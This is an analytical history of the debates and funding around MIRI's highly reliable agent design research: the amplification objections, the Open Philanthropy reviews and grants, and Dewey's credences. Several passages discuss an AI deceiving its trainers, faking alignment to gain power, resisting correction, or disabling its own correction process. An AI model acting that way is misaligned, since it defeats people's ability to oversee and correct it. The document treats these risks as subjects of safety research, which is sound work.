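Yudkowsky thought that training would never produce exactly the behaviour developers wanted, only something close to it, with "weird squiggles" where the system behaved differently. Image classifiers already had such faults and mislabelled some pictures that look ordinary to people. A powerful system is more likely to run into them because its own search for good plans leads it into unusual situations. He did not expect any realistic amount of extra computing power to remove the faults.

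This is especially serious for the first system in Christiano's sequence. Yudkowsky argued that a person of average intelligence couldn't build an aligned and much smarter person even in a thousand years, and that a system able to produce aligned successors better than gradient descent could would similarly have to be very smart and dangerous already. Gradient descent has no motives, but if it produces a slightly misaligned system that then trains the next one, the training process is no longer neutral. Christiano's "crater" of good enough behaviour depends on later systems correcting earlier mistakes, and Yudkowsky objected that the same faults may affect how they make those corrections.

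Christiano replied that developers would train a system on the strange situations it created, and keep doing so as these changed, rather than train it only on ordinary situations before releasing it. He thought the evidence so far was consistent with neural networks adapting in this way. He accepted that the method would not be enough if even a very small number of failures could be fatal. For example, a system that fails once in 10,000 decisions will fail about 100 times in a million. That is tolerable if the developers can correct each failure, but not if one of the failures disables the correction process.

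Christiano therefore wanted a system that might make many ordinary mistakes but never an irrecoverable one. This requires much less than matching human intentions exactly, because the system can stay well away from anything that might be catastrophic. He hoped that this caution would not make the task much harder, and that training could distinguish cautious systems from those that would fail catastrophically in some rare case. The second hope is more doubtful, because a deceptive system would behave well in exactly the cases its trainers were likely to check.

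Yudkowsky also thought that a willingness to accept correction would be hard to produce. He granted that it was probably simpler than all of human values, but believed that it went against the normal structure of intelligent thought. He compared the task to building a superintelligence that is perfectly rational except that it believes 51 is prime. Such a mind may be possible, but 51 is 3 times 17, so almost everything it learns about arithmetic would give it some reason to abandon the belief. Training it on examples of people pretending that 51 is prime would probably not preserve the belief as it became smarter. If deference to people is equally unnatural, the problem applies to any system that people expect to do their research and remain under their control, with or without amplification.

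### Can small safe steps add up?

Amplification also needs a way to combine many modest pieces of thinking into something much more capable. As Yudkowsky understood the plan, people or trained systems would inspect each piece and judge whether it was intelligent, aligned and open to correction. He objected that the reasoning people can put into words is only part of their intelligence. Someone who can discuss Go but cannot learn from playing it lacks an important ability. To supply that ability, one of the pieces would have to be something like "learn an intuition for Go by playing Go", and the overseer would need to know whether learning that intuition was safe.

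Yudkowsky thought that anyone who could recognise which local steps would add up to an aligned intelligence could use that knowledge to build one directly. He drew an analogy with flight. People had to understand aerodynamics to build aeroplanes, and once they did, they had no need to join birds into larger and larger flying platforms. He also doubted that such a complicated scheme would work on an early attempt, or after only about six months of extra work, while rival projects went ahead at full speed. He pointed out that generative adversarial networks, which train two networks against each other, had not become stable that quickly.

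The argument that checking requires the same knowledge as building is too strong in general, since a mathematician can often follow a proof they could not have discovered. But checking a proof is easy because there are agreed rules for each step, and nobody had comparable rules for judging a newly learned intuition.

The machine-learning researcher in Dewey's thread had a related worry about the human at the start of the process. People may be fairly safe because their memory and computing power are limited, rather than because their way of thinking is safe. An organisation of many fast copies would remove those limits. Like the doubt about small steps, this objection applies specifically to amplification. Developers who aligned a capable research system as a whole, without building it up from small human judgements, would face neither problem.

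### Would people and their systems get the philosophy right?

Dai's most general objection was about what happens after people build an obedient system. Some questions about values and decision-making have no experiment or proof to settle them, and when people think about them, their views tend to diverge, as they do in politics and religion. Dai thought researchers knew almost nothing about how philosophical progress works. Even after someone found a promising approach, he expected researchers to need decades to understand the subject well enough to build a process for working out what people really value. An AI trained on human judgement might be no better at this than the people it learned from.

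Taylor answered with a thought experiment in which an AI puts some people in a secure, comfortable place, gains as much power as it can, and asks them after 100 years what to do next. The AI would need to solve very little philosophy. Dai replied that the place would be an obvious target for hostile AIs, which could, for example, send the people there a manipulative message. He also thought that rival AIs might merge into coalitions, and that an AI that had to wait for slow human decisions could lose to them or join on bad terms.

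Christiano thought the AI would need to understand only what it means for the people to stay safe and in control, which is much easier than solving the philosophical questions. He admitted that a later hurdle, such as a destructive technology or a philosophical mistake, might still arrive before people were ready, but argued that this would at most halve the value of aligning AI. Let P1 be the probability that people learn to coordinate well before dangerous AI arrives, and P2 the probability that they do so before the later hurdle. If there is no later hurdle, solving alignment is worth 1 − P1, the probability that people would otherwise have been unprepared. A later hurdle reduces this to P2 − P1. If P1 is 20 per cent and P2 is 60 per cent, the value falls from 80 to 40 per cent.

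Claiming that the value falls by no more than half amounts to claiming that people who had failed to coordinate before AI would have at least an even chance of coordinating before the next hurdle. Dai thought this was far too optimistic. He added that philosophical hurdles are worse than destructive technologies in one respect, because most AIs have a reason to prevent destruction, but unaligned AIs would gain from acting while aligned ones waited for people to think.

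This objection applies to inheritance however people build the first system, because even an obedient and capable system could give them a persuasive but mistaken theory of decision-making. MIRI later came to prefer a first AI with a limited task, which narrowed the disagreement. One reply to Dai recommended building the least powerful system that could stabilise the world, then using the time it bought to decide what to do. Christiano thought that people might make the same philosophical mistakes without AI, and that the questions deserved the urgency MIRI gave them only if early decisions about AI would commit people for a long time.

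## What did Open Philanthropy's reviewers find, and why did it fund MIRI anyway?

Open Philanthropy had to decide how much to give MIRI while researchers were still arguing about whether AI could be made safe without the theory. In 2016 it asked specialists to read some of MIRI's recent work and help it judge how relevant the agenda was to the risks of advanced AI and how much progress MIRI had made on it.

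### How the review worked

MIRI submitted five papers or results from the previous 18 months, all of them on HRAD. One was Fallenstein and Kumar's software for a theorem prover that reasons about itself. The other four concerned logical uncertainty:

- *Optimal Predictors*, an unfinished draft by Vadim Kosoy.
- *Inductive Coherence*, on probabilities that respect the logical relations between mathematical statements.
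- *Asymptotic Convergence in Online Learning with Unbounded Delays*, on learning from results that take longer and longer to arrive.
- Logical induction, which MIRI had not yet written up.

Open Philanthropy had four technical advisers: Christiano, Jacob Steinhardt, Christopher Olah and Dario Amodei. Two of them reviewed each of the four written papers. It also recruited seven computer science professors and one graduate student from outside. Each paper on logical uncertainty got two outside reviews. Fallenstein and Kumar's paper got only one, because few people had the right background. (That makes seven reviews from eight people, a difference Open Philanthropy doesn't explain.)

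Logical induction got no outside review because MIRI had asked Open Philanthropy to keep the result confidential when Open Philanthropy was recruiting reviewers. MIRI instead presented it to Christiano and Dewey, who each wrote a review.

Beckstead explained in an email to MIRI that the outside reviewers would judge whether the results were new, hard to get and useful for understanding reasoning. He did not want them to judge whether the work would reduce the risk from AI, a question that went to the advisers. Dewey separately spent about 100 hours trying to understand the agenda and its relevance. At the end he, Beckstead, Karnofsky and the advisers met for a day to compare their impressions.

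### What the reviewers thought

Both the outside reviewers and the advisers generally found the work "technically nontrivial, but unimpressive". Open Philanthropy's *Anonymized Reviews of Three Recent Papers from MIRI’s Agent Foundations Research Agenda* (2016) contains nine of the reviews, five from outsiders and four from advisers, which vary a good deal from paper to paper.

Fallenstein and Kumar's paper got the best reviews. Its outside reviewer estimated that about 20 people in the world had the background to start such a project immediately, but that one of them could probably finish the software in well under a year. The reviewer found the paper exceptionally well written but wanted to see the method used on a real program that updates itself. One adviser thought it was the most impressive MIRI work they knew of, but still rated it "less promising than usual" as safety research. This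 adviser expected AI systems to use logic when it was useful, but not to rely on proving theorems as their basic way of reasoning. The other adviser thought the paper was about as promising as most AI safety proposals.

*Asymptotic Convergence* received the worst reviews. One outside reviewer thought any competent graduate student with mathematical maturity could derive its main results "in a day or two". Another estimated that an expert would need a couple of weeks, plus a month or two to write a correct argument. This reviewer also found gaps in the proofs and thought the paper came close to defeating its own purpose. It addresses a problem caused by reasoners' limited computing power, but its method can use unlimited computing power.

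An adviser made the most useful criticism of *Inductive Coherence*, which was that a strong reasoner is different from a safe one. *Inductive Coherence* defines a kind of reasoning that eventually makes good use of certain patterns. A system could meet this definition and still be certain of something false today, as long as it would correct the error after more computation. A weaker system that missed those patterns could be safe if it assigned the right amount of uncertainty to its conclusions.

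The adviser cited double Q-learning as an example of more promising research. Q-learning, a popular method of training AI systems by reward, tends to overestimate how good a situation is. Double Q-learning corrects for this, and it improved the performance of modern systems. It addresses a known fault in a system that people use, while the guarantee in *Inductive Coherence* applies only in the long run. Logical induction, a later result, has the same limitation, so it did not fully answer this objection.

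According to Open Philanthropy's summary, the advisers thought the submitted work amounted to roughly what an intelligent but unsupervised graduate student might produce in one to three years. A supervised student would have been substantially more productive. The comparison is a poor measure of MIRI's total output because it covers only the submitted work, which MIRI had weighted towards newer staff at Open Philanthropy's request. Soares later wrote, however, that MIRI had put out only ten papers directly related to its agendas between January 2015 and March 2016.

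On relevance, the advisers agreed most strongly that the agenda was especially unlikely to be useful if transformative AI (AI that changes civilisation dramatically) arrived within 20 years through deep learning. Open Philanthropy concluded that MIRI had made limited progress and that the agenda had little potential to reduce risk compared with other research it might fund. It called the second conclusion particularly tentative. Some advisers thought that versions of the research could be very valuable if MIRI pursued them well.

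### What MIRI had predicted

Before the reviews began, Beckstead asked MIRI to predict how they would turn out. Soares (2016) published his answers in *Comments on the Open Philanthropy Project's Anonymized Reviews*. For each paper, he gave the probabilities of a "bad", "meh" and "good" reception from the outside reviewers, and warned that he had not thought very hard about the numbers.

| Paper | Bad | Meh | Good | What happened |
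|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fallenstein and Kumar | 25% | 65% | 10% | One favourable outside review |
| *Optimal Predictors* | 40% | 35% | 25% | Very mixed reviews |
| *Inductive Coherence* | 20% | 60% | 20% | Neither outside reviewer was much impressed |
| *Asymptotic Convergence* | 35% | 57% | 8% | Both outside reviews were largely negative |

Soares correctly expected little enthusiasm from the reviewers, though he underrated the paper they received best. He had also written that he would be quite surprised if they found serious technical flaws. After one reviewer criticised the proofs in *Asymptotic Convergence*, he conceded the argument was "a bit lax", and Jessica Taylor posted clarifications.

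MIRI also predicted, more broadly, that reviewers would probably be unimpressed unless they had far more time to discuss the work, whether or not MIRI had made substantial progress. If that was true, the poor reviews were only weak evidence against MIRI, but specialists reading its papers also could not give a funder much reason to support it.

In an email from before the reviews, Yudkowsky had suggested why this might happen. He wrote that progress in AI safety mainly meant getting clearer about the concepts, and he expected the ideas that eventually went into safe AI systems to be so simple that a reviewer would think, "Oh I could have thought of that." When MIRI's proofs looked difficult, he thought it was because MIRI was still "flailing around" in a confusing subject. His example of a simple idea was the causal model, whose core is easy to state even though Pearl proved many complicated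 things about it.

This is a plausible account of how new concepts develop and a fair warning against judging research by the difficulty of its proofs. But many simple ideas lead nowhere, and an outside reviewer has no obvious way to recognise the few that will matter.

Soares accepted much of the criticism. He agreed that neither *Inductive Coherence* nor *Asymptotic Convergence* was particularly compelling by itself. MIRI was interested because each paper captured one part of good reasoning, and the simplest methods for the two parts conflicted. Its attempts to combine the two led to logical induction. Soares also agreed with an adviser that a principled reasoner using probabilities would probably avoid the self-reference problems that arise for proofs, and said MIRI wanted to turn that intuition into a theory.

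He attributed the remaining disagreement partly to differing views on how hard alignment would be without a principled understanding of an AI system's reasoning. He also thought basic research could change which kind of AI came first more easily than the advisers believed.

### An argument about the review

Commenting on MIRI's fundraising post on the Effective Altruism Forum in October 2016, Gregory Lewis called parts of the review "frankly concerning". Soares had attributed the poor reception partly to differences between MIRI's assumptions and other people's. Lewis thought it more likely that MIRI was working on the wrong problem or not doing much good research. He pointed out that Dewey and Christiano had both worked with MIRI before, and found it hard to imagine MIRI getting a fairer hearing.

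Soares called the choice of papers an honest miscommunication. He had meant to warn Open Philanthropy's staff that the papers were little evidence of the quality of MIRI's technical work, but he believed the staff thought he doubted only the outside reviews. So MIRI was surprised when Open Philanthropy gave so much weight to its advisers' reviews of those papers. MIRI had also offered a paper from a leading AI conference, which Soares thought reviewers would find more impressive, but Open Philanthropy left it out because it didn't meet other criteria.

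He blamed himself for some of the confusion with Dewey. He had at first tried to answer Dewey's questions about specific failures directly, although MIRI did not choose its research on the basis of such failures. Halfway through the process, Dewey wrote a summary of what he had learned, and it revealed many misunderstandings that neither man had noticed.

Lewis was right that MIRI could not keep asking donors to trust arguments it had failed to explain to a sympathetic specialist in 100 hours. He bet Carl Shulman $1,000 at even odds on whether Open Philanthropy's next review would be more favourable.

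### Why MIRI got $500,000

Open Philanthropy considered giving MIRI $1.5 million a year for two years, which would have paid for four to six more full-time researchers. It decided against this mainly because it had doubts about the research. But it thought a case could be made for any amount from zero to $1.5 million a year, and chose $500,000 for one year as the amount that best signalled its attitude. MIRI expected to raise $1.6 million to $2 million from other sources in 2016, so the grant would make up between a fifth and a quarter of its income.

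One argument for the grant was that the reviewers were uncertain. Few people were clearly qualified to judge the research, and Christiano, the adviser who had thought about the subject longest, was the most optimistic about it. If MIRI was right, the money could do a great deal of good, especially since traditional funders were unlikely to provide it. A small chance of a very large benefit can justify a grant even when the donor expects the research to fail.

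Open Philanthropy also had reasons to fund MIRI that did not depend on the papers. It credited MIRI with describing the alignment problem in depth as early as 2001, when very few others paid it much attention. It thought that MIRI brought new people into the field without drawing them away from better places to work, and that some people should study how the standard approaches could go wrong. It also thought MIRI's newer machine-learning programme might produce better results. Part of the money was a "participation grant", because MIRI's senior staff had spent so much time on the review.

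Open Philanthropy also believed that MIRI's undiplomatic communication had often made mainstream AI researchers more dismissive of the alignment problem, or afraid that working on it would associate them with MIRI.

The grant may also have hurt MIRI's fundraising. Four days before its autumn fundraiser ended, MIRI had received about $384,000, which Soares estimated was perhaps 35 to 60 per cent of what he would have expected from past fundraisers. Lewis suspected that the mixed review had discouraged donors, while Soares worried that they might be expecting Open Philanthropy to pay for everything. Nobody established the cause. MIRI finished about $160,000 short of its $750,000 target and made up the difference with later donations. Despite their doubts, Dewey and Beckstead personally listed MIRI that year among ten "reasonably strong options" for individual donors.

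Open Philanthropy said it would probably renew the grant after a year and reassess MIRI more thoroughly after two. To keep its support after that, MIRI would need a stronger and more easily assessed case for its theory, impressive results in machine learning, or some other new benefit.

### What changed in 2017

The increase came sooner. In October 2017, 14 months after the first award, Open Philanthropy recommended $3.75 million over three years. That was $1.25 million a year, two and a half times the first year's funding. The total also exceeded the $3 million over two years that Open Philanthropy had declined to give in 2016.

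Open Philanthropy funded MIRI mainly because of a "very positive review" of logical induction, the one item that no outsider had reviewed in 2016. It did not name the reviewer, but described a machine-learning researcher interested in AI safety whom at least one of its close advisers rated as outstanding and who had a similar reputation across the field. It had not previously found anyone with comparable qualifications who was so excited about MIRI's technical work. By then it had also made several other AI safety grants, so it worried less that a large grant would look like a special endorsement of MIRI.

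One expert's enthusiasm is some evidence, but limited, because Open Philanthropy had already consulted a dozen people, and the more people a funder asks, the more likely it is to find someone who loves the work. The review was also better evidence of the research's quality than of its relevance. Most of the advisers' opinions and arguments still left Open Philanthropy sceptical, and Dewey had published his own doubts about HRAD a few months earlier. But Open Philanthropy now saw a stronger case for the claim that MIRI's research had "a nontrivial chance of turning out to be extremely valuable".

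That is a reasonable basis for a grant, but it is much weaker than MIRI's claim that the theory had to come before capable AI. A funder can support HRAD as insurance while expecting people to manage without it. But the new assessment was more favourable than the old one, so Lewis conceded his bet, and his $1,000 went to MIRI at Shulman's request.

### The later grants, and their end

Open Philanthropy's general support for MIRI grew with each award after that:

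| Date of award | Amount | Period | Average per year |
|---|---|---|---|
| August 2016 | $500,000 | 1 year | $500,000 |
| October 2017 | $3,750,000 | 3 years | $1,250,000 |
| February 2019 | $2,652,500 | 2 years | $1,326,250 |
| February 2020 | $7,703,750 | 2 years | $3,851,875 |

The 2019 grant period overlaps with the 2017 one, so MIRI was receiving more each year than either grant's average suggests. Open Philanthropy's *Machine Intelligence Research Institute — General Support (2019)* says the total includes money added that November, and also lists a separate $150,000 grant to retrain people to work on AI safety. The five awards come to about $14.8 million.

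MIRI (2020) called the last award its largest grant to date. Together with about $1.06 million still to come from the 2019 grant, it would give MIRI $4.38 million a year for two years, or roughly 60 per cent of its predicted budget. Good Ventures' *Machine Intelligence Research Institute — General Support (2020)* records $6,243,750 of the new money. The remaining $1.46 million was originally meant to come through a partnership with Ben Delo, a co-founder of the cryptocurrency exchange BitMEX, but Open Philanthropy decided against the partnership and other funders paid instead.

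The reasoning behind these sums is much harder to follow than in 2016. For both the 2019 and the 2020 grant, Open Philanthropy said that it saw the basic pros and cons much as before. It said that a committee on support for effective altruism had set the amount by combining its members' judgements. It offered no new assessment of the research. The money was also for MIRI as a whole, including fellowships, workshops and internships, so the increase in funding doesn't show that Open Philanthropy had become more convinced of HRAD.

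The 2020 grant, which covered 2020 and 2021, appears to have been the last. Open Philanthropy does not seem to have explained publicly why it did not renew the grant. MIRI was changing its research plans in those years, which may have been part of the reason, but that is a guess.

Dustin Moskovitz, who was behind the original money through Good Ventures, his philanthropy with Cari Tuna, later supported MIRI directly. MIRI's *Announcing major new donations, and recapping the 2025 fundraiser* (2026) reports that he gave $10 million, more than any of Open Philanthropy's grants to MIRI. An anonymous donor had already given $2.9 million to complete MIRI's $6 million fundraising target. By then MIRI was raising money to hire people with policy experience, clear writers and public spokespeople as well as researchers, so his donation is weak evidence of what he thought of HRAD.

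### Did the advisers share a bias?

A critic of the 2016 review can point out that Open Philanthropy asked people committed to one approach to judge a rival one. All four advisers had just co-written *Concrete Problems in AI Safety*, a paper about making machine-learning systems safer, and MIRI noted that Open Philanthropy had expressed interest in funding related work. One adviser's list of better approaches than *Asymptotic Convergence* included papers by Christiano and Steinhardt, though the adviser called the list "a very biased sampling of the literature".

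Open Philanthropy also funded OpenAI, giving it $30 million in 2017, eight times its new grant to MIRI. Amodei and Christiano both worked at OpenAI by then, but only Amodei did at the time of the review. Christiano was still at Berkeley, and he was the adviser who thought best of MIRI, so his later job is a poor explanation for the negative verdict.

The outside reviews partly answer this criticism, because the finding that most of the work was technically unimpressive did not depend on Open Philanthropy's advisers. The outside reviewers, who were not advisers, were also unimpressed by two of the three finished papers. One reviewer, who had looked at a few other MIRI papers, was enthusiastic about the general area but thought the researchers had "no real computer science sensibilities". The specialist in theorem provers liked Fallenstein and Kumar's paper much more.

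The finding about relevance depended on the advisers, because Beckstead had not asked the outsiders about the risk from AI. Open Philanthropy also shared the advisers' outlook, and said its intuition was that safety research works best when closely tied to the latest machine learning. MIRI disputed this assumption, so a panel with someone who rejected it would have been a better test. Such a person would have been hard to find outside MIRI's circle, and Open Philanthropy gave the shortage of qualified judges as a reason to fund the work despite the review.

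The advisers did say what would prove them wrong. The one who reviewed *Inductive Coherence* thought the research might matter if future AI differed radically from the systems of the time, if progress was so fast that any preparation was valuable, or if computing power became almost unlimited. Soares did not dispute their forecast that, by default, people would build very capable AI without a principled understanding of its reasoning. The success of deep learning since 2016 therefore supports a prediction that both sides made. It doesn't settle whether people can align such systems without the theory, and the advisers' shared outlook could have misled them on that question.

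### What the funder's staff wrote later

In October 2024 Open Philanthropy published a guide to its staff's main writings on AI and stressed that it had no "institutional view" because its staff often disagreed. Several of these writings bear on whether people can leave alignment work to AI systems.

Karnofsky, who left Open Philanthropy in 2024, came closest to endorsing part of Christiano's plan. In 2022 he described three hopes for avoiding the main risks, none of which requires people to finish HRAD first. People might learn to read the "digital brains" of AI systems and see what they were aiming for. They might also limit what the systems could do, or use some AI systems to criticise, supervise and even rewrite others. The first would help with Fallenstein's worry that monitors could not understand a system that lacked a clean design. The third resembles inheritance, though an AI system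 can check another's work without being able to develop a theory of reasoning.

His colleagues gave reasons to doubt that the first systems would be trustworthy. Ajeya Cotra argued in 2022 that an AI takeover was more likely than not if companies raced to train the most powerful systems they could in the most straightforward way. In 2023 Joe Carlsmith examined whether an AI might pretend to be aligned during training to gain power later, and called this a "disturbingly plausible outcome". Such a system could be excellent at alignment research and still give people results that served its own ends. Tom Davidson suggested training models to deceive so that researchers could learn to detect deceptive models.

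MIRI had named deception as a predictable failure in 2017, and some of Open Philanthropy's staff later came to share that concern. They mostly looked for remedies in training, testing and supervision, as Open Philanthropy's advisers had wanted to do in 2016.

Open Philanthropy changed its name to Coefficient Giving in November 2025, according to Longterm Wiki. Before then, *An update from Good Ventures* announced that the foundation would leave a few smaller causes that made up less than 5 per cent of its yearly grants, and would not by default enter new ones in the near term. It generally planned to keep increasing its grants in the areas it already supported through Open Philanthropy, including the risks of advanced AI.

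## How did Daniel Dewey arrive at a 10 percent credence?

In mid-2017, between Open Philanthropy's first two grants to MIRI, Dewey wrote in *My current thoughts on MIRI's "highly reliable agent design" work* that he had a credence, or degree of belief, of about 10 percent that HRAD would be very helpful. While the 2016 reviewers had judged particular papers, Dewey considered what the whole theory would be worth if researchers got most of the way to finishing it.

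Dewey didn't claim much precision, and he put question marks after two of his figures. Colleagues, advisers and MIRI staff had read a draft of the document, and many of them disputed his arguments or his numbers, sometimes in opposite directions. He thought parts of it were very likely mistaken, though he couldn't tell which. He published it anyway because he could have gone on revising for a long time, and he wanted people outside a small circle to be able to correct him.

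### The four numbers

| Credence | Claim |
|---|---|
| 25% | HRAD will produce a description of reasoning that people can usefully apply to advanced AI systems |
| 20% | Mature HRAD would significantly help researchers build aligned AI, if they did relatively little other alignment research |
| 10% | Mature HRAD would still help significantly if they did a reasonable amount of other alignment research |
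| 75% | Other research, especially learning to reason from humans, is more promising than HRAD |

The 20 and 10 per cent figures are both conditional on HRAD having reached "a high level of maturity", so they leave out the chance that MIRI would never get that far. If MIRI had a one in five chance of finishing in time (an invented figure, since Dewey gave none), the 10 per cent figure would mean only a 2 per cent chance that its research would end up helping.

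Dewey thought that HRAD would probably not apply, and he was also concerned that few AI researchers supported it. He said that together these concerns gave him "something like" a 20 per cent credence that HRAD would help significantly. The concerns overlap, because he took the researchers' lack of interest partly as a sign that HRAD would not apply. If HRAD can help only where it applies, a 25 per cent chance of applying and a 20 per cent chance of helping significantly imply that a theory that applies has an 80 per cent chance of helping significantly, though Dewey didn't get the 20 per cent by multiplying.

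Going from 20 to 10 per cent means that other research would make HRAD unnecessary in half of the cases where HRAD would have helped by itself. If the chance of this were 75 per cent, HRAD would matter in only a quarter of those cases, and the result would be 5 per cent, half of Dewey's figure.

The multiplication is wrong for two reasons. First, the 75 per cent figure compares another line of research with HRAD, and that research could be the better bet and still fail, or succeed without making HRAD unnecessary. Second, multiplying assumes that the success of other research is independent of whether HRAD would help, but Dewey thought the two were connected. Significant problems with learning to reason from humans would make him both more pessimistic about technical alignment research in general and more optimistic that HRAD would be useful.

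Suppose, for the sake of illustration, that 75 per cent really was his credence that other research would be enough without HRAD. His other figures then determine the rest:

| | Other research is enough | Other research is not enough | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| HRAD would help by itself | 10% | 10% | 20% |
| HRAD would not help | 65% | 15% | 80% |
| Total | 75% | 25% | 100% |

When other research falls short, HRAD helps in 10 cases out of 25, or 40 per cent, which is twice its overall rate. There is a 15 per cent chance that nothing works. Dewey did not publish this table, but it fits both parts of what he said about a failure of learning from humans, and it shows that his numbers can be consistent.

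### Would the theory fit real AI systems?

Dewey described HRAD as a "complete axiomatic approach", whose end product would be a set of axioms that fully describe some aspect of reasoning. Researchers would choose the axioms because they, or the properties that follow from them, seem desirable in themselves. He gave four reasons for doubting that anyone could use such axioms on an advanced AI system.

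Dewey's most important reason was that he knew of no case where anyone had used a complete description to fix or avoid a problem in a real AI system. He expected that if HRAD were going to apply to advanced systems, some early results would already apply to current ones, at least if the two were similar. He allowed that people might not have tried hard enough. He thought serious attempts would be very informative and were the most likely way for his credence to go up.

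Two very accomplished machine-learning researchers had told him that AIXI, the ideal agent that HRAD was meant to improve on, was a useful source of inspiration. Dewey thought a theory of logical uncertainty might inspire people in the same way. But potential inspiration is a much weaker case for HRAD than the one he understood MIRI to be making, since a researcher can get a good idea from AIXI without being able to use it to determine whether a system is safe.

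His next reason came from the literature and from talking to researchers. He gathered that relating these descriptions to neural networks would be extremely hard, that very few people thought it promising compared with other theoretical work, and that past attempts had done little to help researchers understand the systems they were building.

He also worried that concepts such as Solomonoff induction might not help explain real systems. In principle, someone might describe a recurrent neural network, which reads a sequence one item at a time, as an approximation to Solomonoff induction, since both predict what comes next. But the two work so differently that the description might not help anyone understand how the network works or predict when it will fail.

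Dewey's last reason was that an ideal reasoner would take too much computation to run, so engineers would have to use an approximation. A good approximation might not exist, or it might lose the properties that made the ideal attractive. He said he had gathered no evidence on this.

A large part of the 25 percent came from the possibility that advanced AI would not look much like the systems of 2017, and Dewey didn't know how to get evidence about that. By his reasoning, the figure should fall the longer neural networks remain the leading kind of AI.

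Several people thought he had set HRAD too hard a test. *Goalpost for usefulness of HRAD work*, a page on Issa Rice's wiki, contrasts the demand for complete axiomatic descriptions with MIRI's easier goal of finding simple core ideas that engineers could adapt. The commenter who compared HRAD to temporal logic argued similarly that a theory covering only one part of an AI system could still be useful. Another commenter, who signed as Eli, expected finished HRAD to be general enough to give real insight into early advanced systems, as Pearl's theory of causes gives "a little" insight into neural networks.

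The best objection to the 25 per cent figure is that Dewey's evidence is about complete descriptions, and partial theories have a much better record. But "a little insight" may be much less than the significant help that his 20 and 10 per cent figures refer to, and a partial theory would not support the claim that all of HRAD had to come first.

One commenter in the thread thought Dewey had been too kind to HRAD, which they said had no way of learning from experiments and ignored the physical resources that computation uses. A sensible system would put less effort into choosing oil for its bearings than into working out what counts as a human, so it needs a way to divide its computing power among decisions, and making that division also takes computing power. A theory that leaves this out may describe systems nobody would build. Someone replied that limits on computation would probably matter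 a great deal, but that MIRI could still be right about other parts of the problem.

People were still having this argument in August 2026, in the comments on *What just happened*, Richard Ngo's retrospective on AI alignment. One commenter was a mathematician who had worked on agent foundations very early, and whose result is the basis of a paper on programs that cooperate by proving things about each other. The mathematician saw little connection between the field and the AI systems companies were building, and described it as "only" an extremely fun area of mathematics and philosophy. Another commenter doubted that intelligence was simple enough for a theory like those in physics. Ngo answered that before Newton or Darwin, hardly anyone could have imagined that such simple theories would explain so much. That is a good reason not to rule out a theory of reasoning, but it doesn't make one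 likely. People remember the subjects where a simple theory turned up, and Ngo conceded that not every subject has had one.

### The argument from lack of advocates

Dewey would have expected a very promising research programme to win more strong supporters among AI researchers, especially those he considered most thoughtful about the risks. The 2016 reviews were his most detailed evidence that HRAD lacked this support. He thought the lack of support made HRAD less likely to be good basic science, because a reasonable number of outsiders should recognise good basic science even when its style is unfamiliar. He also thought it made HRAD less likely to apply to systems like those of the time, because researchers would have found it more interesting if it did.

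The obvious reply is that MIRI was bad at explaining itself. It was not part of academia, and its papers didn't read like academic papers. Dewey accepted that this accounted for some of the indifference but gave three reasons for thinking it wasn't the main cause:

- The reviewers generally described the papers' questions, conclusions and purpose accurately, and some praised Fallenstein and Kumar's paper. He would have expected people who were put off by MIRI's manner to be vaguer and more dismissive.
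- He had talked at length with Open Philanthropy's technical advisers and was fairly sure that they were judging the research itself. Their assessment was probably his "single biggest data point" on this question. He was only moderately confident about the outside reviewers, whom he knew less well.
- Other topics that MIRI had proposed did attract researchers. People at the Center for Human-Compatible AI in Berkeley were publishing on how to specify values and how to keep AI systems open to correction, and Stuart Russell, a prominent computer scientist who led the centre, had made value alignment a central theme of his work.

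The third reason is particularly good because it compares ideas from the same unusual organisation. If MIRI's reputation had been the whole problem, its other topics should have suffered too.

Dewey then gave a counterexample to his own argument. He was "pretty sure" that MIRI's decision theory was a very significant step forward in philosophy. He based this mainly on the judgment of a very small number of philosophers who had seriously evaluated it, and partly on the absence of good objections. Yet it had far fewer advocates among professional philosophers than he would expect for very promising work. He kept his high opinion of it and attributed the shortage of advocates to social dynamics and poor communication.

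He treated HRAD differently because he had no similar group of AI researchers who had studied it carefully and been impressed. This is a fair reason, although both samples were small and the advisers shared a background in machine learning. The counterexample weakens his conclusion about the quality of HRAD research more than his conclusion about its practical use. Decision theory is one of HRAD's four topics, so if MIRI's work on it was excellent, outsiders can evidently overlook good basic research on HRAD. But a theory can be excellent philosophy without helping anyone train a neural network.

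The machine-learning researcher who raised the stepping-stone argument in the thread thought that the AI community's response gave Dewey very little information, because most of the community had never heard of these problems. The researcher expected philosophers to be more receptive because decision theory was already a familiar subject in philosophy. But Dewey had reported that most philosophers had not been receptive either. The researcher's point is a fair criticism of counting advocates across the whole field, but it doesn't apply to the advisers, who had certainly heard of the problems.

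Another participant named eight people besides Christiano who knew MIRI's work from its online research forum, including Stuart Armstrong, Abram Demski and Vadim Kosoy. Open Philanthropy could have consulted some of them for a different outlook, but they were hardly independent, since Kosoy had written one of the papers under review and three of the eight had since joined MIRI. Dewey said he was "frankly not sure" how many advocates it would take to change his mind, and that it would depend on who they were and why they were interested.

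Dewey gave some weight to the views of MIRI's researchers, who disagreed with him. He wrote that they were thoughtful and dedicated and had a good record of thinking about the dangers of AI, so it would be a mistake to give a very low credence, such as 1 per cent, to their being closer to the truth than he was. Deference of this kind can account for much of a low credence. For example, someone who would arrive at 3 per cent from their own arguments, but gives one-tenth of the weight to a colleague who says 80 per cent, ends up at almost 11 per cent. Dewey didn't say how much of his 10 per cent came from MIRI's opinion and how much from his own.

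### Learning to reason from humans

Dewey halved his credence from 20 to 10 per cent to account for what else researchers might do. His main hope was an approach he called "learning to reason from humans". He relied heavily on Christiano's writing but meant to describe a broader family of methods.

In most machine learning, a system learns how to make decisions as a by-product of learning something else, such as which actions bring the most reward. Dewey wanted people to train the reasoning directly, so that the system would learn to reason in ways that match human demonstrations or win human approval. For example, ordinary training might reward a system for recommending medical treatments that help patients recover, however it reached its decision. On Dewey's approach, doctors would also show the system how to weigh up a case, or would judge the steps it took.

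Dewey thought that learning to reason as people do would make a system's decisions safe as well as sensible, because the system would have to go through a series of steps that people endorse to reach a very harmful decision. MIRI worried about systems that look for solutions at the extreme edges of their instructions. Dewey thought a system that had learned human reasoning would not do this, because people don't normally reason that way.

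The approach also offered a way to proceed without first settling decision theory. People do not know which decision theory is correct, and they get by with rules of thumb and sanity checks. A system could learn these too, along with human judgements about which actions and consequences are good, bad or doubtful. It would then handle its uncertainty about decision theory roughly as a careful person does.

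A second part of the proposal was caution. Dewey wanted systems to check in with people more often, and to act more conservatively, when they:

- are in an unfamiliar situation;
- are not confident that people would approve of their reasoning or decisions;
- are not confident about the consequences;
- are considering something that could do significant harm.

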